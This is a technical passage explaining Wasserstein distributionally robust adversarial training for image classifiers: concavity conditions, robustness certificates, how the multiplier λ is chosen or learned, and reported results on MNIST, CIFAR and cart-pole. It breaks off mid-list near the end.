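Suppose that the loss is smooth in the input, so that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of Euclidean distance. A Taylor expansion around any point x' then gives, for any other point x'',

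J(x'') ≤ J(x') + ⟨∇J(x'), x'' − x'⟩ + (L/2)‖x'' − x'‖².

The squared distance from the original image x expands exactly:

‖x'' − x‖² = ‖x' − x‖² + 2⟨x' − x, x'' − x'⟩ + ‖x'' − x'‖².

Write h(x') for the penalised loss J(x') − λ‖x' − x‖². Subtracting λ times the second line from the first gives

h(x'') ≤ h(x') + ⟨∇h(x'), x'' − x'⟩ − (λ − L/2)‖x'' − x'‖².

If λ > L/2, the penalised loss is strongly concave, meaning that it lies below each of its tangent planes by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance from the point of tangency. It therefore has only one maximum, and gradient ascent with a suitable step size approaches it at a geometric rate. Sinha and colleagues state the condition as λ ≥ L because they allow any transport cost with curvature of at least 1. The squared distance has curvature 2, so λ > L/2 is enough.

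The squared-loss example from the previous section fits this rule. The loss x² has L = 2, so the threshold is L/2 = 1, the value of λ at which the surrogate became infinite. At λ = 3, the best perturbation moves 1.4 to 2.1. Gradient ascent with step size 0.1 reduces the remaining distance to that point by 40% at every step, so 15 steps shrink the initial distance of 0.7 to about 0.0003.

Strong concavity also limits how far an image can move. The best perturbation of x lies within ‖∇J(x)‖/(2λ − L) of x. Taking the root mean square over the data gives a radius of at most Υ/(2λ − L), where Υ is the root mean square length of the input gradients. Raising λ to make the search easier therefore also lowers the limit on the radius. In the squared-loss example, Υ = 2 and the radius equals the limit, 1/(λ − 1). Concavity does not always keep the radius small, since in this example the search stays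 concave as λ falls towards 1 while the radius grows without bound.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem needs four constants that limit how quickly gradients change.

| Constant | Which gradient it limits | Per unit change in |
|---|---|---|
| L_ww | gradient in the weights | the weights |
| L_wx | gradient in the weights | the input |
| L_xw | gradient in the input | the weights |
| L_xx | gradient in the input | the input (the L above) |

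For λ > L_xx, changing the weights by one unit moves the best perturbation by at most L_xw/(λ − L_xx). The gradient of the surrogate therefore changes for two reasons: the weights have changed, and the loss is now taken at a different input. Adding the two effects gives the smoothness constant of the surrogate,

L_φ = L_ww + L_wx L_xw / (λ − L_xx).

Let Δ be the amount by which the initial value of G exceeds its minimum, σ² a bound on the variance of the gradient from a single sampled image, and ε the accuracy of the ascent, so that the penalised loss at the x' it finds is within ε of the maximum. With a constant step size of √(2Δ/(L_φσ²T)), Sinha and colleagues prove that after T steps

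average of E‖∇_w G‖² ≤ σ√(8L_φΔ/T) + 2L_wx² ε / (λ − L_xx).

The first term halves when T quadruples, the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent on a smooth non-convex function. Robust training therefore needs more steps than ordinary training only because L_φ is larger than L_ww. The second term does not shrink with T, so longer training can't remove the error left by an inaccurate ascent. Both terms grow as λ approaches L_xx. For example, reducing the gap λ − L_xx from 1 to 0.01 makes the second term 100 times larger.

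A small gradient means training has reached a nearly stationary point, which may not be the best set of weights. If the loss is also convex in w, stochastic methods can find the minimum, again at a rate of 1/√T.

The theorem requires the smoothness constants to hold for every setting of the weights, and it places no limit on the weights. Even logistic regression violates this requirement, because the loss log(1 + e^(wx)) has second derivative w²/4 in x at x = 0, which exceeds any fixed L_xx once w is large enough. The theorem is still relevant if the weights stay bounded during training, but L_xx then depends on how large the weights become, which is unknown when choosing λ.

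### Networks with kinks

The slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 where its input crosses zero. At such a jump, no finite L bounds how fast the gradient changes, so no λ can make the penalised loss concave there.

For the loss max(0, x), a single data point at x = −0.1 and λ = 1, the gradient at the data point is zero, so gradient ascent stays there and returns a penalised loss of 0. The true maximum is at x' = 0.4, where the loss is 0.4, the transport cost is 0.25 and the penalised loss is 0.15. The ascent fails in this way for every data point less than 1/(4λ) to the left of the kink at x = 0, so a larger λ narrows this region but does not eliminate it.

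Appendix B of Sinha and colleagues shows that finding the worst perturbation within a box around the input is NP-hard for some ReLU networks, a result they credit to Katz and co-authors. The proof encodes 3-SAT as a question about the network's output. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with three terms per clause can be true, and no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The result concerns the hardest networks rather than typical ones, and it is stated for a box constraint rather than a penalty. It rules out a general guarantee for ReLU networks, but an attack on a particular network may still find the worst perturbation.

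Sinha and colleagues therefore use exponential linear units (ELUs), which output x for positive inputs and e^x − 1 for negative ones. The slope of an ELU rises continuously to 1 at zero. With an ELU in the example above, the slope at x = −0.1 is 0.90, and gradient ascent with a small enough step reaches the only maximum, at x' = 0.4. But if λ is below the threshold, the search objective can still have several maxima in an ELU network.

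### The certificate and the implied radius

Once training has finished, λr + G(w, λ) is an upper bound on the network's worst-case loss at every budget r, by weak duality. Sinha and colleagues call it a certificate of robustness. At one budget it is exact. Let T(x) be the input that attains the maximum in φ_λ(x), and let r̂ = E_P[‖T(x) − x‖²] be the average cost of moving every image to its T(x). Then

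λr̂ + E_P[φ_λ(x)] = λr̂ + E_P[J(T(x), y)] − λr̂ = E_P[J(T(x), y)].

The right-hand side is the loss under a distribution that the adversary can reach with budget r̂, so it cannot exceed the worst case. The left-hand side is an upper bound on the worst case. Both sides therefore equal the worst case, and λ is the optimal multiplier at r̂. The implied radius is the square root of r̂. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) contains a lemma to the same effect for Wasserstein distances of general order, and notes that for a fixed model the implied radius tends to shrink as λ grows.

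The implied radius is hard to predict before training. For a loss that never exceeds M, rearranging the upper limit on λ from the previous section gives r̂ ≤ (M − E_P[J])/λ. With M = 10 and λ = 0.37, the value used in the digit experiments below, this only guarantees that the radius is at most 5.2. The average image in that dataset has a Euclidean length of 9.21, so this bound allows changes more than half as long as the image.

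A certificate for the training images does not automatically cover new ones. If the absolute loss is at most M, Sinha and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the worst-case loss around the true distribution is at most

λr + E_{P_n}[φ_λ(x)] + ε_n(t),

for all weights, budgets and multipliers at once. Here P_n is the training sample of n images, and the error term ε_n(t) shrinks like 1/√n. They also show that the implied budget on the sample is close to its value on the true distribution. Both errors grow with the complexity of the model, roughly as √(d/n) for d weights. That exceeds 1 for any network with more weights than training images. The authors concede that bounds of this kind may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave the error term out of their plots.

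A more practical alternative is to compute the certificate on a set of test images. Duality holds for any distribution, so the bound applies to those images with no statistical error, but it does not cover images outside the test set. The bound also covers every pointwise attack of radius √r, because the pointwise ball lies inside the Wasserstein ball.

### What an inexact search does to the certificate

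If the ascent stops short of T(x), the certificate may be too low to be a valid bound. When the penalised loss h is strongly concave, its value at the stopping point x̂ is at most ‖∇h(x̂)‖²/(4λ − 2L) below its maximum, so adding this amount to the certificate corrects for the shortfall. The correction requires a reliable value for L. Without concavity, a zero gradient does not show that the ascent has reached the maximum. In the ReLU example, the ascent gives φ_λ = 0 and a certificate of 0.25 at r = 0.25, but the adversary can reach a loss of 0.4 with that budget by moving the data point to 0.4. The correct surrogate of 0.15 would have given a certificate of exactly 0.4.

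Comparing the certificate with the attack that produced it does not reveal such errors. For any x̂, however poor, adding λ times its transport cost to its penalised loss gives its unpenalised loss, so the certificate at the computed budget always equals the loss of the computed attack. A proper check needs a separate attack that is stronger or starts from different points. If that attack finds a higher loss within the same budget, the certificate is wrong.

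### Experiments on synthetic data and digits

In their first experiment, Sinha and colleagues train networks with two hidden layers, of four and two units, to classify points drawn from a Gaussian distribution in the plane. The label depends on whether a point lies inside or outside a circle of radius √2, and a gap around the circle separates the classes. With λ = 2, the penalised loss is strongly concave over the training data for the ELU network.

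About 70% of the points belong to the inner class, so a robust classifier should place its boundary further out, where fewer points can be pushed across it. Fixed-λ training moves the boundary further out than ordinary training or the fast-gradient method, which perturbs each input by a single gradient step of fixed length. The boundary from fixed-λ training is nearly circular with ELUs but lopsided with ReLUs. This agrees with the theory, though the evidence is pictures for one very small problem.

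The main experiment trains a convolutional ELU network on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, with λ set to 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of an image, or about 0.37. The paper reports that the inner problem is strongly concave at this λ for 98% of the training images, so the theorem's assumption fails for the remaining 2%. It suggests checking concavity by computing second derivatives at each training image, and calls this check approximate. The check can miss a second maximum further from the image.

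The other methods need a radius instead of a multiplier. The researchers trained their own network, computed its implied budget r̂, and then gave each of the other methods a pointwise radius of √r̂. These methods were the fast-gradient method, an iterated version of it, and the projected-gradient method, which takes many steps and moves the image back into the ball of that radius after each one. All networks classified at least 99% of the unperturbed test images correctly. Under projected-gradient attacks in both the l_2 and the l_∞ norm, every form of adversarial training had lower error than ordinary training, and fixed-λ training had the lowest. The paper plots the attack results and the implied radius as curves and vertical bars, without giving numbers.

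Matching the radius does not make the training adversaries equally strong, because an adversary of order 2 is often stronger than a pointwise one with the same radius. Part of the advantage may therefore come from training against a stronger adversary rather than from the concave search. However, the test attacks were pointwise, which should have favoured the competing methods.

The paper also plots the certificate, computed on the training set, against the worst-case loss on the test set. The two curves nearly touch at the implied radius. This is evidence that robustness carries over from training to test images, but it doesn't independently show that gradient ascent found the worst perturbations, because both curves rely on the same kind of ascent.

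The appendices test the method beyond the range the theory covers. Halving λ to about 0.18 gives the adversary a larger budget. The inner problem then fails to be strongly concave for more than 10% of the images, and the differences between the methods become less apparent. Another test used the same fixed multiplier to attack networks trained with different values of λ. Lowering the training λ brought diminishing gains in robustness.

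The authors used a different conversion to set the radius for competing methods trained in the l_∞ norm. They measured the largest pixel change in each of their own perturbed images and took the average. This radius is relatively large because an l_2 adversary concentrates its changes on a few pixels. With a small training budget, fixed-λ training matched the competing methods. With a large one, it did better on clean images and against small attacks, but worse against large attacks, especially in the l_∞ norm.

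The concavity argument does not extend to the l_∞ norm. If one pixel has changed by 0.1, changing a second pixel by 0.05 leaves the largest change at 0.1, so the penalty is flat in that direction and can't cancel the curvature of the loss. For this case the paper proposes a heuristic that alternates a gradient step on the loss with a step that caps all pixel changes at a common threshold, found by sorting the changes. The trends were similar, but the convergence theorem no longer applies. This is a serious gap because much of the work on adversarial images measures perturbations in the l_∞ norm.

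In a simple TensorFlow implementation, training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary stochastic gradient training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

### Balancing a pole

The method also works outside classification. In the cart-pole task, a program learns to keep a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right, and an episode ends after 400 steps or when the pole falls or the cart moves too far. Sinha and colleagues used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state. In the robust version, an adversary shifts the next state to lower the reward, and incurs a penalty of λ times the shift's transport cost. The researchers then changed the physics by doubling the pole's mass, halving its length or making gravity five times stronger.

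| Environment | Steps with ordinary training | Steps with robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavy pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Short pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Strong gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Each figure is an average over 1,000 trials. In three easier environments, with a lighter or longer pole or weaker gravity, both versions reached the maximum of 400 every time. These gains are large, and none of the new environments appeared in training. But the paper does not compare the method with other robust methods. The implied radius depends on the program's current policy and changes as the program learns, so an equivalent fixed radius could not be defined for the fast-gradient method.

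### Choosing the multiplier for unseen domains

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, used a fixed multiplier to train a model on one kind of image so that it would work on kinds it had never seen, such as street scenes in different weather. No attacker is involved, and the changes can be large and visible. They therefore measured transport cost in the network's last hidden layer, as half the squared distance between the features of two images. The transport cost stays low if the features stay similar, even when the pixels change a great deal.

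In each of K rounds, their algorithm trains the network as usual, perturbs a sample of images by gradient ascent on the penalised loss, and adds the results to the training set. Each round penalises distance from the previous round's images, so the shifts can accumulate. The total distance from the original data therefore depends on both K and λ.

Volpi and colleagues point out that when the target domain is unknown, λ cannot be chosen in the usual way, by trying several values on held-out data. For digits, they trained seven networks, one for each power of ten from λ = 1 down to 10^−6, and for each test image used the network with the most confident prediction. For street scenes, they used only λ = 1 and called the value arbitrary.

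The digit networks were trained on 10,000 MNIST images and tested on house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), a modified version of MNIST (MNIST-M), synthetic digits (SYN) and another set of handwritten digits (USPS). The table gives the accuracy of single networks after four rounds, with λ set to each power of ten from 10^−6 to 10^4.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Lowest over all λ | Highest over all λ |
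|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3% | 30.4% | 34.6% |
| MNIST-M | 54.8% | 56.7% | 60.1% |
| SYN | 40.6% | 41.8% | 45.0% |
| USPS | 78.9% | 76.3% | 78.4% |

The method helps on the three datasets that differ most from MNIST, whatever the value of λ, and slightly hurts on USPS, which resembles MNIST. This suggests that a poor choice of λ does little damage, but also that λ may not have controlled the strength of training. At λ = 10^4 the best perturbation should barely change an image's features, so the result should be close to ordinary training, yet accuracy on SVHN was 34.0%, possibly because the ascent took 15 steps of fixed size, which can overshoot when the penalty is steep. At λ = 10^−6 the penalty is so weak that the number of steps probably limited the movement more than λ did. In either case the images are not the maximisers that the theory assumes, and λ does not determine the radius.

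On the street scenes, the method mostly improved segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel by the type of object it shows. The score is the average overlap between the predicted and true regions. For a network trained on a highway at night, the score on a winter city rose from 10.9 to 22.0. But for networks trained on the city in spring, the method scored lower than ordinary training in nine of ten test conditions. The paper reports no strong link between λ and performance in this task.

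### The dispute over the required radius

Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, object that a fixed λ may be optimal for some radius but is not guaranteed to be even close to optimal for the radius one needs. They also point out that Sinha's and Volpi's theory requires smooth gradients, whereas their own method, which replaces λ with input gradients, requires only a Lipschitz loss. A Lipschitz loss is a weaker assumption on images with bounded pixels.

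Experiments by Sinha and colleagues support the objection. When they used the same multiplier to attack networks trained by different methods, the average squared distance that the test images moved differed by orders of magnitude. It was smallest for their own network, because its loss was the flattest around the data. One can therefore infer little about the radius from λ without also knowing the network, which keeps changing during training.

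They reply that they aimed to guarantee small to moderate robustness with little computation, not to reach a chosen radius, and that the implied radius can be calculated after training. The certificate is also not tied to the λ used in training. For a trained network, minimising λr + G(w, λ) over λ gives the best bound the dual allows at any required r.

This answers the objection for evaluation but not for training. Minimising over λ afterwards measures how robust the finished network is at the required radius, but it doesn't show whether different weights would have been better there. Someone who must defend against a specified radius, as in a benchmark that allows pixel changes of 8/255, would have to update λ during training or train several networks with different λ, each taking 5 to 10 times the computation of ordinary training. If the required radius puts λ below the concavity threshold,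 the method also loses its guarantees, which are the main reason for fixing λ. A fixed multiplier therefore makes most sense when no particular radius is required and the network is smooth.

### Penalty and constraint are not always equivalent

The reply would be stronger if every penalised solution also solved the constrained problem at its implied radius. *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) describes the two formulations as equivalent from a Lagrangian perspective and lists Sinha's method among the penalised ones. Their equivalence depends on whether the model is fixed.

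For a fixed model this is true, except on the straight stretches and at the corners described in the previous section. Any λ large enough for a best perturbation to exist is optimal at its implied budget, and every positive budget has at least one optimal λ.

Once training also chooses the model, the equivalence holds in one direction only. The argument here is a derivation from the dual formula, not a result that Sinha or Bai and their co-authors state. Define g(λ) as the minimum of G(w, λ) over w. The constrained problem at budget r is

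minimise over λ ≥ 0: λr + g(λ).

If λ_r solves this problem, the weights that solve the constrained problem also minimise G(w, λ_r), so every constrained solution is a penalised solution for some λ. The converse holds only if every λ minimises λr + g(λ) for some r, and this fails wherever g lies above its convex hull. For fixed weights, G is convex in λ because it averages maxima of straight lines, but g is the minimum of G over the weights and need not be convex.

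An invented example with two models shows what can go wrong with a fixed multiplier. There is one data point at x = 0, inputs lie between 0 and 1, and p = 2. Model A ignores its input and has a loss of 1 everywhere. Model B has the loss 2x², which is zero at the data point but grows as the input moves away from it. For a budget r ≤ 1, the worst-case loss is 1 for A and 2r for B, so B is better when r is below 0.5 and A is better when r is above it. In the penalised problem, the surrogate loss is 1 for A and max(2 − λ, 0) for B.

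| λ | Surrogate of A | Surrogate of B | Model chosen | Implied budget | Its worst-case loss there | The other model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0 | B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At λ = 1.5, penalised training selects B and gives an implied budget of 1. At that budget, A's worst-case loss is half of B's. At λ = 0.5, it selects A and gives an implied budget of 0, at which B has zero loss. No multiplier strictly between 0 and 2 is optimal for the constrained problem at any budget. The implied budget also rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0 as λ increases, so someone who retrains with different values of λ to reach a required radius can't count on the radius moving in one direction.

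The problem disappears if the loss is convex in the weights and the set of allowed weights is convex. The penalised loss J(x', y) − λ‖x' − x‖² is then jointly convex in w and λ for every x'. Taking the supremum over x' and averaging over the data preserve joint convexity, and minimising over w then leaves a convex function of λ. This function is g, so every positive λ at which g is finite matches some budget. In the example, choosing A with probability θ and B otherwise makes the expected loss θ + 2(1 − θ)x², which is linear in θ. If the adversary must act before the draw, g(λ) becomes the convex function that equals 1 − λ/2 up to λ = 2 and zero after that. Every λ between 0 and 2 now matches the budget 0.5.

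A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the equivalence is not guaranteed, but a weaker version holds if the loss is smooth and each image has a unique best perturbation. If training stops at weights where the gradient of G(w, λ) is zero, the gradient of the worst-case loss at the implied budget r̂ is also zero there, because λ is the optimal multiplier at that budget and small changes in it have no first-order effect. Stochastic gradient descent is guaranteed to find at most a stationary point in either formulation, so fixing λ is no worse by that standard. But the stationary point may be a poor solution to the constrained problem, even a local maximum, because the penalised objective plus λr̂ is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss at other weights.

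## Solving for the multiplier at a chosen budget

Training with a fixed λ reveals the radius only afterwards. To defend against a radius chosen in advance, we can treat λ as an unknown and minimise the dual objective over it. For a given network, write this objective as

D(λ) = λδ^p + E_P[φ_λ(x)].

The minimum of D is the worst-case loss V(δ). The slope of D requires no extra computation, because it depends only on how far the current attack has moved the data.

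### The derivative in λ

Let T(x) be a best perturbation of x at the current λ, and let c = E_P[‖T(x) − x‖^p] be the mean cost of these perturbations. At another multiplier λ', the adversary can still choose T(x), though it may no longer be the best choice. Hence

φ_λ'(x) ≥ J(T(x), y) − λ'‖T(x) − x‖^p = φ_λ(x) − (λ' − λ)‖T(x) − x‖^p.

Averaging over the data and adding λ'δ^p gives

D(λ') ≥ D(λ) + (λ' − λ)(δ^p − c).

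The right-hand side is a straight line in λ' that touches D at λ and never rises above it. Wherever D has a derivative, it is therefore

D'(λ) = δ^p − c,

the budget minus the mean cost of the current perturbations. If the perturbations cost more than the budget, λ should rise. If they cost less, λ should fall. Where an image has several equally good perturbations, D may have a corner, and each choice of T(x) gives the slope of one line through it.

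D is convex in λ, as G is, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. This holds for any network, as long as the attack finds the best perturbations.

In the two-point example with squared loss, the derivative at δ = 0.5 is 0.25 − 1/(λ − 1)². At λ = 11 it is 0.24, which is positive, so λ is too high. It is zero at the optimum, λ = 3.

### Flat and steep regions

Gradient descent repeats the update λ ← λ − αD'(λ) with step size α. Starting from λ = 11, it reaches the answer in twelve steps with α = 4 but never reaches it with α = 10.

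| Step | λ with α = 4 | λ with α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 11.00 |
| 1 | 10.04 | 8.60 |
| 2 | 9.09 | 6.27 |
| 3 | 8.15 | 4.13 |
| 4 | 7.23 | 2.65 |
| 5 | 6.33 | 3.82 |
| 6 | 5.47 | 2.58 |
| 7 | 4.67 | 4.10 |
| 11 | 3.01 | 4.08 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 2.63 |

The difference comes from the curvature of D, 2/(λ − 1)³, which is 0.002 at λ = 11 and 0.25 at λ = 3. Near the minimum, each step multiplies the remaining error by about 1 − α/4. This factor is 0 for α = 4 and −1.5 for α = 10. With α = 10, a step from near the minimum therefore lands farther away on the other side, and λ eventually alternates between about 2.6 and 4.0. In this example, every step size above 8 fails in the same way.

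A step size α that is safe near the minimum lowers λ slowly from far above it. The derivative can't exceed the budget δ^p, so λ falls by at most αδ^p per step, which is 1 for α = 4. Upward steps have no such limit. At λ = 1.2, where the transport cost of the perturbations is 25, a single step with α = 4 raises λ to 100.2, and coming back takes about 100 more steps. Starting with λ too high and capping the upward steps is therefore sensible.

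The best step size also depends on the radius. In the example, the curvature at the optimum is 2δ³, so the step size that removes the error fastest is 1/(2δ³), which is 4 at δ = 0.5 and 500 at δ = 0.1. Searching over the product κ = λδ instead reduces this dependence. The optimal κ is 1 + δ, which falls only from 1.5 to 1.1 between these two radii, and the best step size rises from 1 to 5.

One can also repeatedly multiply λ by the ratio of the implied radius to the required one, which avoids choosing a step size. Starting from λ = 11, this gives 2.2, 3.67, 2.75, 3.14, 2.93 and 3.03. For a linear loss and p = 2, the rule finds the optimal λ in one step. It isn't guaranteed to work in general, and it sets λ to zero if the attack fails to move any image.

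### Searching on a finished network

If the network no longer changes, bisection is the simplest reliable method. It needs only the sign of the derivative.

```
low, high = an interval that contains the optimal λ
repeat m times:
    λ = (low + high) / 2
    find the best perturbation of every image at λ
    c = mean cost of these perturbations
    if c > budget: low = λ
    otherwise:     high = λ
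```

Each round halves the interval. With the upper limit of 38 on λ from an earlier example, twelve rounds find λ to within 0.01. Almost all the computation goes into the attacks. With 10,000 images and 15 ascent steps per attack, twelve rounds take 1.8 million gradient evaluations, the same number as 36 passes of ordinary training through 50,000 images. Starting each attack from the previous round's perturbation can reduce the number of steps, but it may carry over a poor local maximum.

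Golden-section search compares the value of D at two points inside the interval and discards the part beyond the worse one. It reuses one of the two values in the next round, so each round again takes one attack on the whole dataset. But the interval shrinks only to 62% of its length each round, so the same precision takes about 18 rounds. Since every attack also gives the mean cost with no extra computation, there is seldom a reason to use a method that ignores it.

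An approximate λ is good enough for a certificate but not for an attack that must match a given radius. At λ = 3.3 in the two-point example, the dual bound is 2.26, barely above the true value of 2.25, because D is flat at its minimum. But the implied radius is 0.43 instead of 0.5, and the attack's loss is 2.06.

Sometimes no single attack matches the budget exactly, as in the four-image example with p = 2 and a budget of 0.09. Bisection still converges to the optimal λ of 1.56, and mixing the perturbations from the two ends of the bisection interval then meets the budget exactly.

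For the error rate, sorting the images by transport cost and moving those with the lowest cost first replaces the search for λ. If the last image moved has transport cost D_i, then λ = 1/D_i. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021) derive this greedy rule from linear programming duality in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*. The transport costs are hard to compute for a deep network, however.

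Ho-Nguyen and Wright also show that when the budget is too small to move even one image completely, the worst-case error is the ordinary error plus the budget divided by η, the lowest transport cost of moving a correctly classified image until it is misclassified. The multiplier is 1/η throughout this range. For a small enough budget, the most robust classifier therefore has the largest η among the classifiers that make the fewest errors on the data. This extends the classical maximum-margin classifier to data that no available classifier can separate perfectly.

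### Training the weights and the multiplier together

During training the network changes, so a value of λ that matches the budget today may miss it tomorrow. The full problem is

minimise over w and λ ≥ 0: λδ^p + E_P[φ_λ(x)],

where φ_λ depends on the weights w. The weights and the multiplier minimise the same objective, so they do not pull against each other as multipliers and model weights do in many other constrained problems. Only the perturbed images maximise.

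Solving for λ by bisection before every weight update would multiply the cost of training many times over. Alternating updates are cheaper:

```
repeat:
    hold w fixed: attack a large sample and update λ, several times
    hold λ fixed: train w on many batches, as with a fixed multiplier
```

Five updates of λ on 1,000 images each, once per pass through 50,000 images, add 5,000 attacks to the 50,000 that training needs anyway, or 10%. Joint stochastic updates avoid even this:

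```
for each batch:
    find perturbed images x' by K steps of gradient ascent at the current λ
    c = mean cost of the perturbations in the batch
    λ = max(0, λ − α(budget − c))
    w = w − (learning rate) × (mean gradient of J(x', y) in w)
```

Each image takes K gradient evaluations for the attack and one for the weights, the same as with a fixed λ. Updating λ only requires averaging the transport costs already computed during the attack.

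The joint update has a useful property that follows from adding up its steps. If λ never reaches zero, then after T batches

average cost over all batches = budget + (λ_T − λ_0)/(αT).

If λ stays within a bounded range, the average cost approaches the budget even if λ never converges. In the oscillating example above, the costs alternate between 0.39 and 0.11, which average 0.25. But the attack's loss averages only 2.21 instead of 2.25, because the worst-case loss is concave in the cost budget. The average cost can therefore match the budget over a whole training run while nearly every attack is too strong or too weak.

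Solving for λ also finds solutions of the constrained problem that penalised training could not reliably reach in the previous section. In the two-model example with a budget of 0.3, minimising over both the model and λ selects model B with λ = 2 and a worst-case loss of 0.6, compared with 1 for model A. With a budget of 0.8, the same minimisation selects model A with λ = 0. These results assume a search over both models, and gradient steps from one model may still end in a local minimum.

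The convergence theory is strongest when the loss is convex in the weights. Blanchet, Murthy and Zhang (2018) study losses that are convex functions of a linear score, using a rescaled multiplier similar to κ. They show that the adversary can add enough curvature to make the robust problem strongly convex near its solution, even if the ordinary training problem is not. Stochastic gradient descent then needs a number of steps of the same order as in ordinary training.

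These results do not carry over to deep networks, whose losses are not convex in the weights. The update also moves λ to whatever value the budget requires, even if that value is below the threshold at which the search for x' is strongly concave. Imposing that threshold as a lower limit on λ makes large radii unreachable.

### A learned multiplier for image classifiers

In *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) apply the joint update to three established methods that train on pointwise attacks.

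- PGD training, short for projected gradient descent, adds the cross-entropy at the worst image within the radius to the cross-entropy at the original image.
- TRADES looks for the image within the radius whose predicted probabilities diverge most from those of the original, and adds this Kullback–Leibler divergence to the ordinary loss.
- MART weights the divergence by one minus the probability of the correct label, so that images the network is unsure about count for more. It also penalises high probabilities for wrong labels.

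The losses in these methods depend on the original image as well as the perturbed one, and the standard dual has room for only one. Bui and colleagues solve this by treating each data point as a triple (x, x, y). The adversary may move the first copy of the image, while moving the second copy or changing the label has infinite cost. If g(x', x, y) is the loss of any of the three methods, the unified objective is

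minimise over w and λ ≥ 0: λε + E_P[ sup over x' of { g(x', x, y) − λc(x', x) } ].

Here ε limits the average cost. When the cost is a distance, this is the problem of order p = 1, and ε equals both the radius δ and the budget r.

Making the cost infinite for any x' further than ε from x recovers the original pointwise methods. No perturbation can then cost more than ε, so the derivative in λ is never negative and the best multiplier tends to zero. This leaves the highest loss within distance ε of each image. The three methods are therefore special cases of the framework in which λ has no effect.

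For training they replace the infinite cost by a steep one:

ĉ(x', x) = c(x', x) if c(x', x) < ε, and ε + (c(x', x) − ε)/τ otherwise.

Setting τ to twice the attack's step size has been found to work well. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, this gives τ = 4/255, so each unit of distance beyond the radius is penalized about 64 times as heavily as a unit inside it. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023) describes the change as relaxing a hard constraint into a soft penalty.

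The attack starts at a random point within the radius. Each step changes every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, and then pulls the image back towards the original by an amount proportional to λ. After the attack, the multiplier changes to

λ − α( ε − mean of ĉ over the batch ),

which is a gradient step on the dual.

When λ is learned, the other images in the batch affect an image's attack only through the value of λ. An attack at λ = 0.7 perturbs an image in the same way whether a person chose that value or the update produced it, and a fixed λ already lets some images move further than others. Bui and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they argue that a fixed multiplier uses only local information about each image, whereas a learned one also uses global information about the batch.

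### How much the learned multiplier helps

The table shows each method's accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of four strong pointwise attacks, with and without a learned λ. All radii are in the l_∞ norm.

| Method | MNIST, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | CIFAR-100, radius 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 88.9% → 90.0% | 42.5% → 44.8% | 39.3% → 41.9% |
| TRADES | 90.9% → 92.2% | 49.1% → 49.9% | 46.7% → 47.8% |
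| MART | 90.6% → 92.3% | 48.2% → 49.1% | 44.8% → 48.5% |

The gains are consistent, ranging from 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. Each was measured on 1,000 test images, where an accuracy of 45% has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the smaller gains are weak evidence on their own. For a larger network evaluated on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, AutoAttack accuracy rose by 0.9 points with PGD training and 0.6 with TRADES. Accuracy against an l_2 attack rose by 6.5 and 1.5 points, respectively.

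The largest differences appear when the attack radius exceeds the one used in training. On MNIST at radius 0.4, a learned λ raised accuracy from 0.6% to 94.5% for TRADES but only from 2.3% to 22.3% for PGD training. These figures come from PGD attacks alone. At radius 0.5 an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, so an accuracy near 95% at 0.4 may mean the attack failed to find the worst images. On CIFAR-10 at 20/255, the gains were 1.8 to 3.5 points.

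All these attacks are pointwise, although the training problem limits the average transport cost. Bai and colleagues object that earlier papers generally motivated their training methods with distributional threats but used pointwise attacks. The results show that training with a learned λ can help against pointwise attacks, but they don't measure the worst-case loss that the method minimises.

The main comparisons also don't isolate the effect of learning λ. That would require training with the same smoothed cost at several fixed values of λ. In the closest test, Bui and colleagues checked whether larger perturbations alone explain the gain. The learned-λ method's perturbations averaged 0.034 in l_∞ size, slightly above the nominal 0.031, so they also ran ordinary PGD training at radii of 0.034 and 0.037. Averaged over six attack strengths, accuracy changed by +0.75 and −0.07 points, respectively,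 compared with +3.08 for the learned-λ method. A larger radius alone therefore does not explain the gain, but the soft boundary might. They also found that the fixed-λ method of Sinha and colleagues did not perform reasonably, but that method uses a different transport cost.

It is also unclear whether λ settled at the value the dual problem requires. With τ = 4/255, an l_∞ distance of 0.034 has a smoothed cost of about 0.2, more than six times the budget, so the update should have kept raising λ. If the cost is instead the average change per pixel, which was 0.030, the perturbations were just within the budget. On a synthetic dataset with two input dimensions, λ went to zero from every starting value. There is then no penalty, so the number and size of the attack steps determine the radius.

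### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training often reaches its best robustness well before it ends. After the first cut in the learning rate, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, find that learning λ does not prevent the fall. They attribute the drop partly to statistical error, since the Wasserstein ball allows for perturbed images but not for a training sample that misrepresents how common different kinds of image are.

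Their adversary therefore acts in two stages. It first moves the data within the Wasserstein radius, and then changes the probabilities within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of γ. The exact dual has three variables, λ for the transport cost and two more for the divergence. Liu and colleagues consider it intractable for neural networks and use an approximation:

1. Find perturbed images and update λ exactly as Bui and co-authors do, at order p = 1.
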